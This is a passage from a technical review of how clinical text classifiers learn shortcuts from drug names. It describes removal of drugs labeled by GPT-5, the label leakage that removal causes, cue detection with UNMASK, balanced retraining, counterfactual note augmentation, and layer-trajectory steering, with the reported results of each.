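The last step catches invented drug names but not drugs that GPT-5 overlooked. One annotator labeled the diagnoses in 300 notes written by the trained model and agreed with GPT-5 on 85 percent. GPT-5 had missed no diagnoses, but 19 of the 51 it reported were wrong, mostly because it had inferred them from symptoms alone. A person then reviewed all the labels that rested only on symptoms and changed 118 of 186 for the patients and 890 of 1,084 for the generated notes. Nobody reported a similar review of the drug removal, so it is unknown how many revealing drugs remained.

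With the cleaned lists, the average AUROC for recovering a diagnosis was 0.593, compared with 0.568 when the model received the patient's name and personal details but no list. It was clearly above chance for HIV (0.67) and bipolar disorder (0.66). The model did almost as well on patients whose notes it had never processed, so it was probably inferring the diagnoses rather than remembering them. The drugs left on the lists may have helped. Lamotrigine, for example, treats both epilepsy and bipolar disorder, so a rule that removes only drugs "mainly" used for bipolar disorder might not remove it. Ronaghi and colleagues did not test the original lists, so we can't tell how much removing drugs lowered the AUROC.

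To prepare training data, the procedure would need to remove the same drugs from every patient's list, whatever their diagnosis. GPT-5 was instructed to remove nothing if the patient did not have the diagnosis. Suppose 60 of 100 patients with depression take an antidepressant, and so do 10 of 100 patients without it, for example for nerve pain. After the removal, none of the first group's lists contain an antidepressant, but 10 of the second group's still do. A classifier trained on these lists would learn that an antidepressant means the patient is not depressed. When used on complete lists, it would be wrong about most of the patients who take one.

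### What deletion costs

Deleting drug names also removes true evidence, such as levetiracetam among the home medicines of a patient who arrives after a blackout. A developer could keep more of this evidence by masking only the drugs started during the hospital stay. A program would then have to distinguish those drugs from home medicines in a discharge summary, where the same drug often appears in both lists.

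Word lists will also miss misspellings, new drugs and indirect phrases such as "rate controlled". *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes a way to find cues without a prepared list. A language model reads sample texts without their labels and proposes patterns, each written as a short piece of code that checks a text for the pattern. The program keeps the patterns that are statistically linked to a label, both in the data where it found them and in a second dataset. Another language model then edits texts to remove a pattern while preserving their meaning. If the classifier's probability for the linked label falls, the classifier was using the pattern.

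This test confirmed 9 of 10 patterns for a BERT classifier that judged whether one sentence follows from another. It confirmed only 6 for RoBERTa, a closely related model, although both had the same training data. On a sentiment task, it found no patterns that the classifier relied on. Nobody has yet reported a test on clinical notes, where it would be harder to define what counts as removing a drug while "preserving the meaning".

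### Keeping the text

After finding the cues, Ravuru and Srivastava leave them in the text and retrain the classifier's last layer on a balanced selection of examples. For a drug and a diagnosis, the selection would have equal numbers of notes from patients with the disease and patients without it, and half the notes in each group would mention the drug. The drug would then be equally common in both groups, so it would no longer predict the label by itself.

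Balancing works only if there are enough exceptions, so it gets harder as the cue gets stronger. In the invented semaglutide notes from 2019, only one patient without diabetes took the drug, so the balanced selection would contain four notes. In the later notes, the smallest group has 45 patients, so the selection would contain 180 notes.

Another remedy creates the missing examples. Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023), in *Data Augmentations for Improved (Large) Language Model Generalization*, did this for writing style. If one doctor treats most of a hospital's patients with a certain disease, a classifier can learn that doctor's style instead of the disease. They therefore estimated what each patient's discharge summary would have looked like if a different caregiver had written it. They worked with numerical representations of the notes:

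estimated summary = patient's earlier note + (matched patient's summary − matched patient's earlier note).

The matched patient had similar drugs and laboratory results and the same caregiver at first, but a different caregiver at discharge. The classifier trained on both the original and estimated summaries, with the diagnosis unchanged, so style became less useful for predicting the diagnosis. On notes from other hospitals, precision rose by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8. Performance on notes from the original hospital showed no such gain, as one would expect if the method had removed a local shortcut.

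A different team from the one that studied spine surgery later found problems with having a language model rewrite the notes themselves. In *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show an invented pneumonia note that, when rewritten in a new style, loses two of its three discharge drugs and gains a claim that the patient strongly wanted to return to normal activities. To prevent such errors, they have a small medical model mark the terms that must stay before a larger model rewrites the rest. They report better results than earlier methods in predicting readmission, death and length of stay. But this method protects drug names along with other medical terms, so it may weaken shortcuts based on style while leaving treatment cues intact.

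Counterfactual notes for drug names would have to vary the treatment instead of the doctor's style, which is harder to do credibly because treatment affects the patient's condition. If a program deletes a blood-pressure drug from a note but leaves a normal reading, the note describes a patient with untreated hypertension and normal blood pressure. A realistic version would need a higher reading and perhaps new symptoms, which the program would have to invent. Notes written before treatment began would be better training examples, if a hospital has them.

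*Trajectory-Guided Steering* (Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner, 2026) describes a way to correct a language model's answers without changing the notes or the training. The method compares the answer the model favors at an intermediate layer with the one it favors at the last. If both layers favor the same answer and the preference has grown, the method pushes the model further toward that answer. If both favor "yes" but the preference has not grown, it pushes the model toward "no". Otherwise it changes nothing.

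On social histories in which models had inferred drug use from drinking or smoking, the method corrected 79 percent of the errors and made 2.7 percent of the correct answers wrong. Inconsistent answers linked to alcohol and smoking terms fell from 31.7 to 16.8 percent. On discharge summaries labeled for 16 diseases, the method corrected 17.7 percent of the errors and made 1.3 percent of the correct answers wrong. Chain-of-thought prompting corrected 35.7 percent of the errors there but made 47.5 percent of the correct answers wrong.

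All of these tests used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and none examined drug names. The method does not identify which cue led to an answer, so a developer cannot use it to target drug names specifically. If a drug name makes a model steadily more confident of a wrong diagnosis from layer to layer, the method would reinforce the error.
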